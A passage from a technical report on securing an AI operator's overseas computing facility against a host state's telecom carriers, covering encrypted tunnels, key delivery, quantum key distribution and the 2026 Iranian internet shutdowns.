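The carrier sees the two gateways' addresses, the size of each packet and when it passes. It can't tell which engineer is logging in or to which machine, but a sudden half-hour of traffic at 10 gigabits a second would look very much like the arrival of a new model.

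*RFC 9347* (Hopps) describes a way to hide the size and timing of traffic in an encrypted tunnel. The gateways send packets of one fixed size at a constant rate, even when there is no data to send. Earlier versions of this method wasted a lot of capacity because each outer packet could hold only one inner packet. The newer version packs several small packets into one outer packet, or splits a large one across two, and adds filler only when no data is waiting.

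The tunnel's packet rate is its bandwidth divided by the packet size. A 10-gigabit tunnel with 1,500-byte packets always sends about 833,000 packets a second, so the carrier sees no difference when the weights go through. The operator has to pay for the full capacity all the time. Hopps also allows a strictly constant rate only where the user has full administrative control over the path, since such a tunnel would not slow down for anyone else's traffic. A link through the host state hardly meets that condition. The alternative is a tunnel that slows when packets go missing. The carrier could drop packets to slow it, but the change in rate would reflect that interference and not what the operator was sending.

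For MACsec, a 2023 amendment adds privacy protection at the level of Ethernet frames.

### What the cloud companies say they encrypt

The large cloud operators now claim to encrypt the kind of link that the NSA tapped in 2013. AWS (2025) states that it encrypts all traffic between its data centers before the traffic leaves its buildings. *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* describes this encryption as automatic and applied at the physical layer, using optical encryption and MACsec. AWS adds another layer of encryption, and manages the keys for it, when customers send traffic between regions through its main networking services.

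Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* describes how Azure uses MACsec to encrypt traffic between data centers wherever it leaves premises that Microsoft controls. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, Google encrypts traffic at a higher layer, so it doesn't need to trust the lower layers of the network. Its programs authenticate one another with certificates from an internal CA, and their key exchange already includes an algorithm meant to resist quantum computers. This is useful against a carrier that stores encrypted weights in the hope of decrypting them years later, though the model may not be worth much by then.

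These are the companies' own descriptions, which outsiders can't easily verify. They are believable because all three companies had strong commercial reasons to fix the weakness after 2013, but the exceptions matter to customers. Google Cloud's description excludes connections between a customer's data center and Google's network. Customers are also responsible for encrypting connections to a virtual machine's external address.

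#### The stretch between the facility and the cloud

If the operator reaches a cloud backbone over a direct connection, the route is probably weakest inside the host state. Oracle A-Team's *IPSEC over Interconnect* describes the various companies' dedicated connections as mostly unencrypted. Microsoft says that traffic over its ExpressRoute product is not encrypted by default.

Customers can add MACsec encryption only to some private cloud connections. Microsoft offers it on ports that connect the customer's equipment directly to Microsoft's, but not on circuits that another company supplies, because one party has to own the key for the whole physical link. AWS supports it on dedicated connections of 10, 100 or 400 gigabits a second at selected sites. According to Tata Communications' *MACsec Encryption on AWS*, the carrier sells customers in India only hosted AWS connections, which share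 a port and so cannot use MACsec.

Where MACsec is available, it ends at the cloud provider's first router. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* recommends adding IPsec or TLS, and AWS notes that some customers run an IPsec tunnel over the direct connection for end-to-end encryption. The example operator should also run an IPsec tunnel between its own gateways, which works on every version of the product and never gives the carrier a key.

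If the MACsec keys at the two ends of an ExpressRoute connection don't match, the connection stops instead of falling back to unencrypted traffic. This safeguard is worth copying, because a state that can interfere with a line will look for such a fallback if one exists. Seaman describes an attacker who disrupts a user's traffic only when it is encrypted, until the frustrated user turns the encryption off. A host-state carrier could do the same to a tunnel for weeks and blame a technical fault.

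### The four attacks on a private link

Suppose the engineer's login now runs from the training site to the facility through an encrypted tunnel over a private line. The login uses ordinary TLS, and her program accepts certificates from any public CA and any root on her laptop. The tunnel's gateways have fixed addresses and accept only each other's keys, and the operator's resolver answers all DNS lookups from inside the tunnel.

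| Attack | Private line without a tunnel | Tunnel over the public internet | Tunnel over a private line |
|---|---|---|---|
| False public route | No effect | Packets go astray, unread | No effect |
| False DNS answer | Wrong machine, which fails the certificate check | No effect | No effect |
| State root on the laptop | Succeeds | No effect | No effect |
| Genuine certificate from a public CA | Succeeds | No effect | No effect |

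The private line protects only against attacks on public routing. The carrier is still on the path, so it can insert the same kind of interception machine that Kazakhstan used, which works if the state has a certificate that the laptop accepts.

An encrypted tunnel stops the carrier from reaching the TLS connection inside it. The carrier can't read the server's name, forge a reply or present a certificate, whatever is in the laptop's trust store. A tunnel over the public internet protects against reading and impersonation as well as one over a private line does. The private line only makes the tunnel harder to divert, and perhaps faster and more reliable.

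Taking the gateway off the public internet also makes it harder for the host state to get a genuine certificate for the gateway. If admin.facility.example has no public address, a CA has nowhere to send its unencrypted web request, so a host-state carrier can't answer it. The state would have to forge the DNS records first, and a signed domain with a strict CAA record prevents that.

The tunnel protects traffic only between its gateways. If the engineer works from a hotel and her laptop uses the tunnel only for some destinations, the rest of her traffic is as exposed as before. An infected laptop inside the tunnel can reach whatever the tunnel allows.

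### Microsoft's advice to the embassies

After it disclosed the attacks on embassies in Moscow, Microsoft recommended two ways to avoid local providers. An organisation can send all its traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or use a provider whose infrastructure the local government doesn't control or influence, such as a satellite provider.

The tunnel is the better of the two recommendations. If one had already been running, the Windows connection test that the Moscow attackers redirected would have gone through it to the trusted network, and the provider could not have redirected the test.

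The tunnel needs to cover all traffic from the start. A laptop in a hotel often has to open the hotel's login page before it can reach the tunnel, and the Moscow attackers got in through a false login page. The operator can give travelling staff a small router that handles the login page and builds the tunnel, and set their laptops to accept no other connection. Inside the facility, the gateway can do this for every machine.

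A provider free of the host state's influence is hard to find, because a company that sells connections in a country normally needs the government's permission, which the government can withdraw. Even a provider free of that influence answers to some other government, as the American and British taps on American companies' lines illustrate. If the tunnel is sound, the choice of provider matters much less for confidentiality and mostly affects who can watch the tunnel or shut it down.

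#### Where satellite traffic comes down

A satellite link avoids the host state's carriers only if its traffic lands outside the host state. *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (Menth, Flüchter and Haala, 2026) describes how traffic travels on Starlink, the largest satellite network. Starlink assigns each terminal to a point of presence, where its traffic joins the internet. A packet travels from the terminal to a satellite, possibly through other satellites by laser, then down to a ground station and over land to the point of presence.

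Customers can't choose the ground station or the point of presence. One point of presence in Sofia serves users in 29 regions across Europe, Asia and Africa, and the company may later assign a terminal to a different one. The example operator's traffic might land in a country friendly to the host state, or in the host state itself if there is a ground station there.

OneWeb, a competitor, has no links between satellites, so each satellite needs a line of sight to the customer and a ground station at the same time. This makes a ground station in or near the host state much more likely. OneWeb's owner also sells some of the service through national telecommunications companies, for example in Greenland.

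Satellite traffic returns to public routing once it reaches the ground. A false BGP route can then divert it between the point of presence and the operator's American site, unless the satellite provider's network connects directly to the operator's. Starlink lets customers connect at an exchange near their point of presence, but a terminal that moves to another point of presence may lose the benefit.

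Menth and colleagues propose a design in which sensitive traffic enters and leaves the satellite network only at ground stations the customer trusts. This design would suit the facility well, but it is only a research proposal. They also point out that outsiders can eavesdrop on satellite radio links, so traffic still needs encryption inside the network.

Satellite links are good enough for administrator logins. Menth and colleagues cite measurements showing a typical round trip of 40 to 50 milliseconds on Starlink, with an interruption of about 50 milliseconds each time the network reconfigures, every 15 seconds. The links are much less suited to transferring model weights. At 200 megabits a second, the two-terabyte file that takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit fibre would take about 22 hours, and it would have to share the link with customers' traffic.

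### What the law allows

A government that doesn't want foreign companies to bypass its carriers can forbid it, and many do so at least in part.

In China, international traffic must pass through government-approved gateways, and three state-owned carriers supply most international private lines. A 2017 notice from the industry ministry restricts those lines to a company's internal office use and forbids customers to connect data centers with them in order to sell telecommunications services. Transferring weights between an operator's own sites might count as internal use, but carrying foreign customers' requests over the same line might not. China also requires import licences for some high-speed encryption equipment.

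Even a legally installed satellite dish may not keep an operator's traffic out of the host state's reach. In May 2025 the Indian government set security conditions for satellite internet companies that require traffic from terminals in India to pass through ground stations in India, where the authorities can intercept it. Indian carriers' licences have also long forbidden them to encrypt their networks in bulk, and have required official approval for encryption equipment that customers attach for special purposes.

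The United Arab Emirates is more permissive about tunnels. The regulator has said that companies may use them for their internal networks, although a 2021 law punishes people who disguise their internet address to commit a crime. The lines themselves are restricted, since the state has a stake in both companies that supply them. Satellite services also need a licence.

The operator should settle these questions before it signs a contract to build, when it has the most influence. It can then ask for written permission to run its own encryption and keep the keys. A permit that requires it to deposit a key with the regulator, or to use a locally approved device it can't inspect, would undo the protection. So would a rule like Kazakhstan's on state certificates, if the government applied it to tunnels.

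### Traffic that cannot move onto the backbone

The operator can put most of its own traffic in the tunnel. Weights, administrator logins, attestation and clock signals all run between machines that it controls. Software updates can come through the American site, and the operator can renew certificates from there. The rest involves people and organisations outside its network:

- Customers in the host state, who reach the facility through their own local carriers.
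- Local contractors who maintain cooling or power from their own offices, unless the operator lends them equipment that joins the tunnel.
- Email and public DNS lookups for facility.xx.
- Any reports or monitoring feeds that local law requires the facility to send to the authorities.

The tunnel can also carry requests from customers in other countries. Google Cloud's front-end servers around the world accept users' TLS connections with certificates from a public CA, then forward the requests over Google's network. The example operator could put a similar server in Frankfurt and send requests from there through the tunnel. A German customer's traffic would then cross the host state only inside the encrypted tunnel, where a carrier could not present a false certificate.

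Local customers are the largest group the backbone can't help, and they may be the main reason for building in the country. A bank across the street from the facility connects over a host-state carrier, and the bank's computers decide which certificates to accept. A large customer could install one of the operator's tunnel gateways, but that customer must still obey the host government. A member of the public using a phone won't have a gateway.

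Sending local customers through Frankfurt would solve part of the problem. The server's private key would be abroad, and a CA's check of a name such as api.facility.example would no longer pass through the host state's carriers, so the state would find it harder to obtain a genuine certificate. The state could still read the traffic of anyone who had installed its root certificate. Every request would also have to leave the country and come back, which adds delay, and a host state that wants to keep its citizens' data in the country may not permit this routing.

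## Delivering keys outside the host state's networks

A pinned program or a tunnel gateway can reject an impostor only if it already holds the right key, and the easy ways of sending that key to a facility abroad all cross a host-state carrier's network.

### Why two strangers cannot authenticate each other

Suppose the operator unpacks a new server with no keys on it at the example facility and connects it to the training site in California. The two machines run a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In this toy version, *g* is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Real exchanges use numbers far too large to search exhaustively.

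1. The server picks 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8.
2. The carrier holds back the 8, picks 13 and sends 5^13 mod 23 = 21 to California.
3. The training site picks 15 and replies with 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The carrier holds this back too and sends the server 21.
4. The server computes 21^6 mod 23 = 18, and the training site computes 21^15 mod 23 = 7.
5. The carrier computes 8^13 mod 23 = 18 and 19^13 mod 23 = 7, so it now shares a key with each of them.

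Without the carrier's interference, both machines would have computed 2. They can't detect the mismatch by sending each other their results, because the carrier can alter those messages too.

A better protocol would not help, because the new server holds no information about the training site that the host state lacks. The carrier's machine can therefore give any answer the server would accept. The server needs some fact about the operator that reached it by another route.

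A single public key is enough to authenticate the training site. The operator generates a signing key pair, keeps the private half in California and loads the public half onto the server before shipping it. In step 3, the training site also signs the two values in its exchange, 21 and 19. The server sent 8, so the signed values don't match its record and it ends the connection. The carrier can't sign the values the server expects.

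The training site in California still can't verify who is connecting, so the carrier could bypass the server and open its own session, posing as the facility. To prevent this, the operator also has to record the server's public key before the server ships, or give the server and the training site the same secret.

The host state can read a public key in transit without doing harm, as long as it doesn't substitute another. A shared secret has to arrive unread, which is much harder to confirm because copying may leave no trace.

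### What the operator can deliver

| Form of key | What must stay secret | What need only arrive unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Private root | The root's private key, which stays in the United States | The root certificate on each machine |
| Key installed before shipping | The server's private key | Its public key in the operator's inventory |
| Hardware module or staff token | The private key inside it, and the PIN | Its public key |
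| Pre-shared key for IPsec | The whole key, at both ends and on the way | The label that identifies it |
| SSH host key | The server's private key | The public key on engineers' laptops |
| Tor onion address | The service's private key | The address |

#### A root made offline

Organisations that run a private certificate authority often create its root key in a ceremony. A few employees from different departments take a computer that has never joined a network into a locked room and follow a written script. They generate the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key but does not release it in readable form. Each witness writes down the hash of the root certificate, so anyone who later swaps the certificate would also have to alter several people's notes to hide the change. ICANN, which coordinates the DNS root, streams its ceremonies and requires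 at least three of seven outside volunteers to be present before staff can unlock its module.

The operator also needs a backup, and keeping a single copy in one safe is risky. It can encrypt the backup and split the decryption key *s* into five shares, any three of which restore it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. The operator picks a random quadratic *f(x) = s + c₁x + c₂x²*, again in modular arithmetic, and gives each of five keepers one point on it as a share. Three points determine the quadratic and therefore *s*, while two points leave every value of *s* equally likely. All five keepers should live outside the host state.

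#### Keys inside the hardware

At a staging site in the United States, the operator can start each server once, let its security chip generate a key pair, and copy the public key into an inventory while the private key stays in the chip. The operator also records the server's SSH host key and distributes it to engineers' laptops, so that nobody has to accept an unknown key at the first login. With thousands of servers, it is easier to sign the host keys with a private certificate authority that the laptops already trust.

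Staff can carry a token, a small security module that locks after a few wrong PINs. A module can also generate its key after it reaches the facility, so no secret crosses the border. Only the public key then has to get back to California unaltered, and the employee can sign it with their own token before sending it.

The Tor network relays traffic through volunteers' machines to hide who is talking to whom. A Tor onion service has a 56-character address that consists mostly of its public key. As *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* points out, an onion service does not rely on a certificate authority that an attacker could deceive, but its users still need a trustworthy way to learn the right address. The facility could keep an onion address as a backup way for administrators to connect. The host state can try to block Tor, and the network is much too slow for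 transferring model weights.

#### A secret mixed into IPsec

IPsec gateways can authenticate each other with a shared secret, but IKEv2, the current version of the key exchange protocol, does not use that secret to derive the keys that encrypt the traffic. A carrier that records the tunnel's traffic today could decrypt it years later with a quantum computer able to break the Diffie-Hellman exchange. To protect against this, *RFC 8784* (Fluhrer, Kampanakis and colleagues) adds a second secret, the post-quantum preshared key (PPK), which both gateways must hold beforehand.

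The gateways first derive a set of keys in the usual way from the Diffie-Hellman secret and two random numbers. They then apply the pseudorandom function *F* again to three of those keys, this time with the PPK as the function's key, and replace each key *k* with *F(PPK, k)*.

Every key for the tunnel's traffic comes from one of the three keys, so an attacker who has broken the Diffie-Hellman exchange still has to guess the PPK. The gateways use the other two keys in the messages that prove their identities, so the connection fails at that point if the two ends hold different PPKs.

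Fluhrer and colleagues ask for at least 256 bits of randomness in the key. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need about 2^128 steps to find such a key, which is still infeasible. A memorable password is no safer for this purpose than as an ordinary IPsec secret.

An administrator can make the PPK optional or mandatory. The optional setting lets gateways change over one at a time without an outage, but two gateways whose key labels don't match may build a tunnel without the PPK. The operator should therefore make it mandatory before sending any weights. A carrier can then make one gateway give up on the connection by forging a reply indicating that the other has no PPK. Fluhrer and colleagues recommend waiting for further replies before giving up. This works against an attacker who can only inject packets, but a carrier can also drop the genuine reply.

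The PPK does not protect the first control connection between the gateways. From that connection, an attacker with a quantum computer could read the gateways' identities and the address ranges they serve, but not the tunnel's traffic. *RFC 9867* (Smyslov, 2025) describes an extension that protects this connection too.

The PPK normally works alongside certificates, so a thief who copies it still can't impersonate a gateway with today's computers. The standard also allows gateways to authenticate with the PPK alone, which is convenient for a first connection because an employee has to bring only one item. But anyone who copied the key on the way could then pose as either end, so the operator should keep the certificates.

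Fluhrer and colleagues advise against giving a whole group of gateways the same PPK. With a separate key for every pair, *n* gateways that all connect to one another need *n(n − 1)/2* keys, or 45 for ten gateways. The example facility needs only one for each American gateway it connects to.

### The life of the keys at the example facility

#### First enrolment

The operator prepares the servers and the facility's gateway in the United States. It installs two root certificates on each machine, one for current use and one whose private key is kept in a different safe. It then ships everything in sealed crates, while an employee carries the PPK separately on a token. At the facility, she checks the seals and loads the PPK, and the gateway builds the tunnel. Each server then requests a certificate from the operator's certificate authority in California, signing the request with the key in its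 chip. The authority issues the certificate if that key is in the inventory.

If the gateway arrives damaged, the quickest fix is to buy another from a local distributor and download its software and root certificate over the carrier's line. The employee doesn't have to trust the line if she has brought the 64-character hashes of both files on a card and checks the downloads against them on her own laptop before installing anything. Checking the hashes won't detect changes to the gateway's hardware.

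#### Adding a rack

New servers that pass through the American staging site need nothing further. Servers that come straight from a factory in Asia have no keys in the inventory. The manufacturer can send their chips' public keys directly to California over a connection the two companies have already authenticated. An employee at the facility can also check each server by hand and sign its request with a token.

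The certificate authority should refuse any machine whose chip isn't in the inventory, even if the machine presents a valid attestation report. The report shows that the chip is genuine, but not that it is in the building. The host state can buy the same model, run the operator's approved software on it in a government laboratory and request a certificate from there. Requiring a match can leave an expensive rack idle for days while someone corrects an error in the inventory.

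#### Routine rotation

The operator can send most later keys over the host state's carriers. The root signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the servers' certificates. Before the intermediate's certificate expires, the operator generates a new one, has the root sign it and sends it to the facility. Every machine there can check the signature with the root certificate it received in the crate. A carrier can read, delay or drop the new certificate, but it cannot forge one that the machines will accept.

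The operator can also replace the root this way, by using the old root's private key to sign a numbered statement that names the new one. This is safe only if nobody has stolen the old key, since a thief could use it to name his own root. If the operator suspects theft, it can take the private key for the second root certificate, which was included in the first shipment, out of its safe and sign the statement with that key instead. Before shipping the machines, the operator must configure them to let the second root overrule the first.

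Sending secrets over the network is riskier than sending certificates. If the operator sends a new PPK through the existing tunnel and the host state records the transfer, anyone who later breaks the tunnel's encryption or obtains its old keys can read the PPK from the recording. An attacker who steals a signing key next year, by contrast, can't change a certificate the facility accepted this year. It is worth having an employee carry a new PPK to the facility every year or two, perhaps on a maintenance trip, and using the network for everything else.

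Rotation goes wrong when a certificate expires during a long fault on the line. An engineer under pressure may then turn off the date check or get a replacement from a public certificate authority. The operator can make this less likely by sending replacements weeks before they are due.

#### A suspected theft

If a technician's token goes missing, the operator can protect its American machines at once by deleting the token's key from the list of keys they accept, and no carrier can interfere. The operator must also revoke the token on the machines inside the facility, but the carrier can block the revocation message.

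Certificates that last only a day or two solve much of this problem, because a stolen one soon expires unless the authority renews it. But if the facility's connection to the authority is cut for that long, every server there is left without a valid certificate. Once the connection returns, the servers can recover by themselves if the authority still accepts requests signed with the long-lived keys in their chips. Those keys should work only for requesting certificates.

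If someone may have copied the PPK, the operator has to send an employee to deliver a new one by hand. Emailing the new key to the site manager would be faster, but it would put the key on the network that the PPK was meant to protect against. The tunnel's certificates and Diffie-Hellman exchange still protect current traffic while the employee travels, so the operator doesn't have to rush.

#### Losing every key

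A fire at the American site, or a botched change that erases both roots' private keys, could leave the operator unable to sign anything the facility accepts. If three of the five backup shares survive, the operator can restore a root. Otherwise, like the keyless server in the Diffie-Hellman example, the facility cannot verify that anything arriving over the network comes from the operator, so somebody has to travel there with new root certificates and install them on every machine by hand.

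Staff will most want to use the public network at this point, because the service is down and the remedy takes days. It could take weeks if the host state delays the employee's visa, so the operator should always have one or two people with valid visas. It can also keep a sealed copy of a third root certificate at the facility and the matching private key in its home country. The certificate contains nothing secret, so reading it would not help a burglar.

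### Customs, local staff and chip makers

#### At the border

Customs officers can open a commercial shipment, and some countries allow them to demand the password to a traveller's device. The operator's defence against network attacks depends on keys that must pass these checks. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids the host state to open or detain an embassy's diplomatic bag. However, the bag may hold only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, so a company can't count on its home government to carry its keys.

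A public key needs little protection at the border, because staff can compare its hash on arrival with a copy of the hash sent by another route. A telephone call home does not count as another route if it goes over the host state's carriers, particularly now that software can imitate a colleague's voice.

A PPK needs more care, so the operator can split it between two employees who travel on different days. It generates a random number *K₁* as long as the key *K* and computes *K₂ = K ⊕ K₁*, where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. One employee carries *K₁* and the other carries *K₂*. Each number by itself is random and reveals nothing about *K*, but combining them with the same operation gives *K* back. If an officer takes one employee's token out of sight, the operator cancels the delivery and starts again with a fresh key. It loses only the air fare, because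 it has not yet encrypted anything with the old key.

#### Staff with access to the modules

A security module prevents a local employee from copying a key, but not from using it. Someone who can log in to a module that holds a signing key can use it to certify one of the state's machines, possibly within minutes. The host state can also order a resident employee to help, and may forbid him to tell his employer.

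This is another reason to restrict any signing key at the facility to the facility's own names, or to keep none there. Requiring two people's tokens to use the module, one of them approved each time from California, makes misuse even harder. The American office should also receive a signed log of everything the module has signed. The state could make the facility's staff stop sending the log, but the office could treat a gap as a warning.

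#### The chip maker's keys

An attestation report is only as reliable as the manufacturer's key behind it. The XMPP essay criticizes confidential computing, which relies on the chip to keep a machine's data from whoever physically controls the machine. It argues that every current product, including AMD's and Intel's, depends on a vendor's master key, which a state could compel the company to hand over.

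The American government has authority over AMD and Intel, but a government in the Gulf or Central Asia ordinarily has none and would have to steal a key or extract one from a chip. With that key, it could run a program that produces valid reports for a machine with no protection. The inventory limits the damage, because the forged report would also need the private key of a chip that the operator recorded before shipping. To extract that key, the state would generally need the chip, so it would have to intercept the crate or enter the building.

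### What official guidance asks for

No government seems to have published rules for delivering keys to a private AI facility whose host state controls the carriers. NIST's general guidance on key management covers the protection each type of key needs, as well as backup, recovery and compromise. One of its three parts sets out planning requirements for US government agencies, which a private operator can use as a checklist but is not bound by. RFC 8784 assumes that administrators configure the post-quantum preshared key (PPK) out of band, but does not specify how.

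The draft SL5 standard comes closest, because it requires bulk transfers from the most sensitive enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. An operator that follows this rule must still deliver each drive's key separately, which is the same delivery problem on a smaller scale.

NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies*, a 2025 paper from Britain's cyber security agency, recommends post-quantum cryptography, a set of new public-key methods that run on ordinary hardware, as the main protection against quantum computers. According to the paper, pre-shared keys can work in some controlled environments, but distributing and managing them makes large systems difficult to run. The *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, a joint text from France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces, is more favourable to pre-shared keys. It lists combining them with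 today's public-key cryptography as an option wherever secure delivery is feasible.

The example facility has only a few gateways, and staff visit anyway, so NCSC's warning about scale hardly applies. It can use post-quantum key exchange and a PPK together. The cr.yp.to blog's *EuroQCI feedback* (2026) strongly favours post-quantum cryptography but acknowledges that researchers have already broken half of the proposed methods. A 256-bit secret on a token is a simple safeguard in case the operator's chosen method is broken too.

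### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) appears to remove the need for couriers. One site sends single photons in randomly chosen quantum states, and the other measures them. The two sites then compare a sample of the results over an ordinary line. An eavesdropper can't measure the photons without disturbing some of them, so interception appears as errors in the sample. If there are few enough errors, the sites derive a secret key from the remaining results.

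The ordinary line must be authenticated, however. Otherwise, a machine in the carrier's building can run a separate QKD session with each site, as the carrier did with the numbers 8, 19 and 21. The agencies' joint paper says that the sites commonly prevent this with a secret they already share. According to the cr.yp.to blog, QKD then only turns an old key into new ones, which an ordinary cipher such as AES-256 does at very little cost. This slightly understates the value of QKD, because its keys don't depend mathematically on the old secret and stay safe if that secret leaks later. But somebody still has to deliver the first secret, or a public key for checking signatures.

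Distance is a worse problem for a facility overseas. Fibre absorbs photons, so commercial systems typically reach about 100 kilometres. Beyond that, the sites need a chain of trusted nodes, each of which establishes a key with its neighbours and can read any key it passes along. A 10,000-kilometre route would need about 99 nodes, many on the seabed, and the host state would control those on its own territory. Satellites avoid the need for fibre, but most current ones are also trusted nodes and are overhead for only a short time each day. The host state could also prevent the sites from establishing a key by disturbing the photons, since the equipment treats any interference as eavesdropping.

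Official opinion of quantum key distribution is largely negative. In *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography*, the NSA does not recommend it for US national security systems unless its limitations are overcome, and the agency does not expect to certify any products before then, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSA Says Quantum Key Distribution Are Currently Impractical for Protecting National Security* (2020). Britain's NCSC will not support it for government or military use and tells other sectors not to rely on it alone. The government repeated that position in June 2026 when it published *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study it had commissioned from Technopolis. ANSSI, BSI, NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces see only niche uses for now.

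*Applicability of QKD* (2023), which presents the view of the quantum technology company Terra Quantum, calls NSA's scepticism poorly justified and stresses that QKD's security is provable. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the proofs are a real advantage over methods that rest on unproven mathematical assumptions. But the proofs assume an authenticated line between the two sites, and the operator of a new facility abroad doesn't have one until someone has delivered a key.

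## Cutting the facility off and using the cut as leverage

The host state can disconnect the example facility at any time. If it can't read the facility's traffic, it may use that power to push the operator onto a channel it can read.

### Ways to disconnect a site or a country

The two carriers can remove one site from the internet by no longer announcing 203.0.113.0/24 to other networks. Routers abroad lose the route within minutes, and public monitoring stations record the withdrawal. The carriers can make the cut less visible by continuing to announce the route but discarding the packets. Each carrier needs only a filter for the facility's 256 addresses, and the facility will still appear online to anyone who checks the routing tables.

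The carriers can also discard traffic selectively. IPsec and WireGuard packets are easy to recognise, so the state could block the operator's tunnel and leave ordinary web traffic alone. Alternatively, a carrier can switch off the whole circuit.

The registry for .xx can suspend facility.xx, and the name then fails everywhere once cached answers expire. The facility may also lose its certificate, because the CA/Browser Forum's rules require a CA to revoke a certificate within five days of learning that its owner is no longer legally allowed to use the domain, for example because of a court ruling. The rules don't specify which countries' courts count, so the host state might at least be able to argue that a judgment from its own courts against facility.example requires revocation.

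A state can disconnect a whole country in the same ways if most international traffic passes through one company, as it does in Iran.

### Iran's two shutdowns of 2026

Iran cut itself off on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reconstructs the day from traffic records. At 11:42 UTC the state carrier TIC, which handles the vast majority of Iran's international traffic, began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. These carried less than 1 percent of the traffic, so few people would have noticed. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. International phone calls failed too. Yet 98 percent of the country's IPv4 address space was still in the routing tables, according to one monitoring system.

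*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counted the Iranian addresses that answered daily internet scans. The count fell from about 935,000 to about 19,000 by 24 January. The study dates the restoration to 25 January, but Cloudflare (2026) observed only a brief return of traffic that day and a fuller recovery from 27 January.

The second shutdown followed the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February. Cloudflare saw traffic drop that morning to well under 1 percent of its earlier level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put the start on 1 March, when 99 percent of the addresses in their data had stopped answering, though they found signs of partial blocking the day before. The shutdown lasted about 12 weeks, until 26 May. Traffic that day reached only 40 percent of the year's peak, and nearly all the new activity came from Tehran.

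#### What stayed reachable

In late March and early April, about 1 percent of the usual number of addresses still responded. They included parts of a mobile network, the state backbone, TIC's gateway and more than 1,200 addresses at a hosting company, HostIran. A state can evidently keep some data-center customers online while it cuts off nearly everyone else.

The cloud company ArvanCloud also seemed to have survived, but about 98 percent of the observed routes to it led to its sites abroad and never crossed TIC's network. An AI operator could keep a website up this way, but not keep the facility's chips available, because they are all inside the host state.

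#### Signals that misled outside observers

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also probed one address in each announced Iranian block from five cities around the world. About 97 percent didn't answer, but that figure overstates the blocking, since many of these addresses may never have had a machine behind them. The restoration is better evidence of central control. On 26 May about 430 blocks changed state within 18 hours, and the same blocks changed when probed from each of the five cities. The share of Iranian blocks in the routing tables barely moved, from 85.9 to 86.1 percent, whereas in 2019 Iran had withdrawn about 440 blocks.

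After each restoration, the scans showed about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns, but most of them didn't exist. Equipment at Iran's border was answering one kind of query for whole address blocks, always with the same 46-byte reply. An operator checking whether its facility is online should therefore require a signed reply, because a carrier can forge an unsigned one.

### Blocking a strong channel to get a weaker one

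Madory argues that Iran kept its IPv4 routes to let approved users through. Egypt withdrew its routes in 2011 and became completely unreachable. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes the aim as turning the global internet from a public right into a privilege that the state grants. From 13 January, Madory saw a daily pattern in traffic to TIC's network, probably from approved users whose connections passed through its proxies.

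A state that grants network access can attach conditions to it. Suppose the host state can't read the traffic in the tunnel between the example facility and California. Its carriers start dropping the tunnel's packets, and the regulator blames unregistered encryption. The state offers to restore service at once if the operator installs an approved encryption device, deposits a key or lets a state gateway inspect the connections. The operator is paying for 200 megawatts of chips that earn nothing, so its managers may well accept one of these terms for a few days. That could be enough for the state to copy the model weights, or steal a login that leads to them, without breaking the tunnel's original encryption.

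Kazakhstan gave its citizens a similar choice in 2019, when people who refused the state's root certificate lost access to Gmail and other sites. Vice minister Ablaykhan Ospanov nevertheless said people could use the certificate at their discretion, according to OCCRP's *Experts Suspicious about Kazakhstan's Security Certificates*. When Kazakhstan repeated this in December 2020, providers redirected users in the capital to a page with instructions for installing the certificate. Users said they couldn't reach Google, YouTube or Netflix without it, according to a ZDNet report relayed by Slashdot (2020).

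The documented cases all involve ordinary subscribers rather than data-center operators, so the threat to an AI facility is inferred from how Kazakhstan treated its citizens. An operator that gave in would have little reason to announce it, so there may be cases that were never documented.

An operator also has more bargaining power than a subscriber. The host state probably wanted the facility for its economy, and a long block would hurt local customers and alarm other investors. The state might therefore prefer to slow the tunnel or interrupt it at random, which does less damage and is easier to deny.

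The operator can prepare by requiring a signature from California for any change to the tunnel's encryption. Then staff at the facility can't agree to a weaker setting, however hard the regulator presses them. The managers in California still can, so they should decide before an outage begins how long they will tolerate it.

### How long the facility can run alone

An operator that can wait out a block can more easily refuse the state's terms. The facility could keep serving local customers without any foreign connection, as long as the domestic network works and nothing the facility depends on expires. The table estimates how long each item lasts after the foreign connection is cut. The limits for revocation data and public certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum's rules. The other figures are rough because they depend on settings and equipment.

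| What runs out | Time left after the cut | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation tokens | Minutes to hours | Renewed access to the key for the weights |
| Stored DNS answers | Minutes to two days | Lookups of outside names |
| Short-lived private certificates | Up to two days | Connections between servers |
| Revocation data (signed status replies) | Up to 10 days | Programs that insist on fresh data |
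| DNSSEC signatures in a local copy of the records | One to four weeks | Validation of those records |
| Accurate time | Weeks to months | Checks that need precise clocks |
| Public certificate | Up to 200 days | Customers' connections |

Attestation tokens, the proof that a machine has passed its hardware check, usually expire first. If the facility's servers must keep renewing them with a service in California, the facility stops within hours. A server that needs a token only when it starts can keep running with the decryption key in memory, but if it restarts, it is lost for the rest of the cut. If one server in 200 restarts on an average day, about 65 percent would still be working after 86 days.

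The private certificates would cause trouble next if they last only a day or two and the servers have to renew them from California. Missing DNS answers matter less, because the operator can give its servers fixed addresses for one another and install its own DNSSEC key in their resolver.

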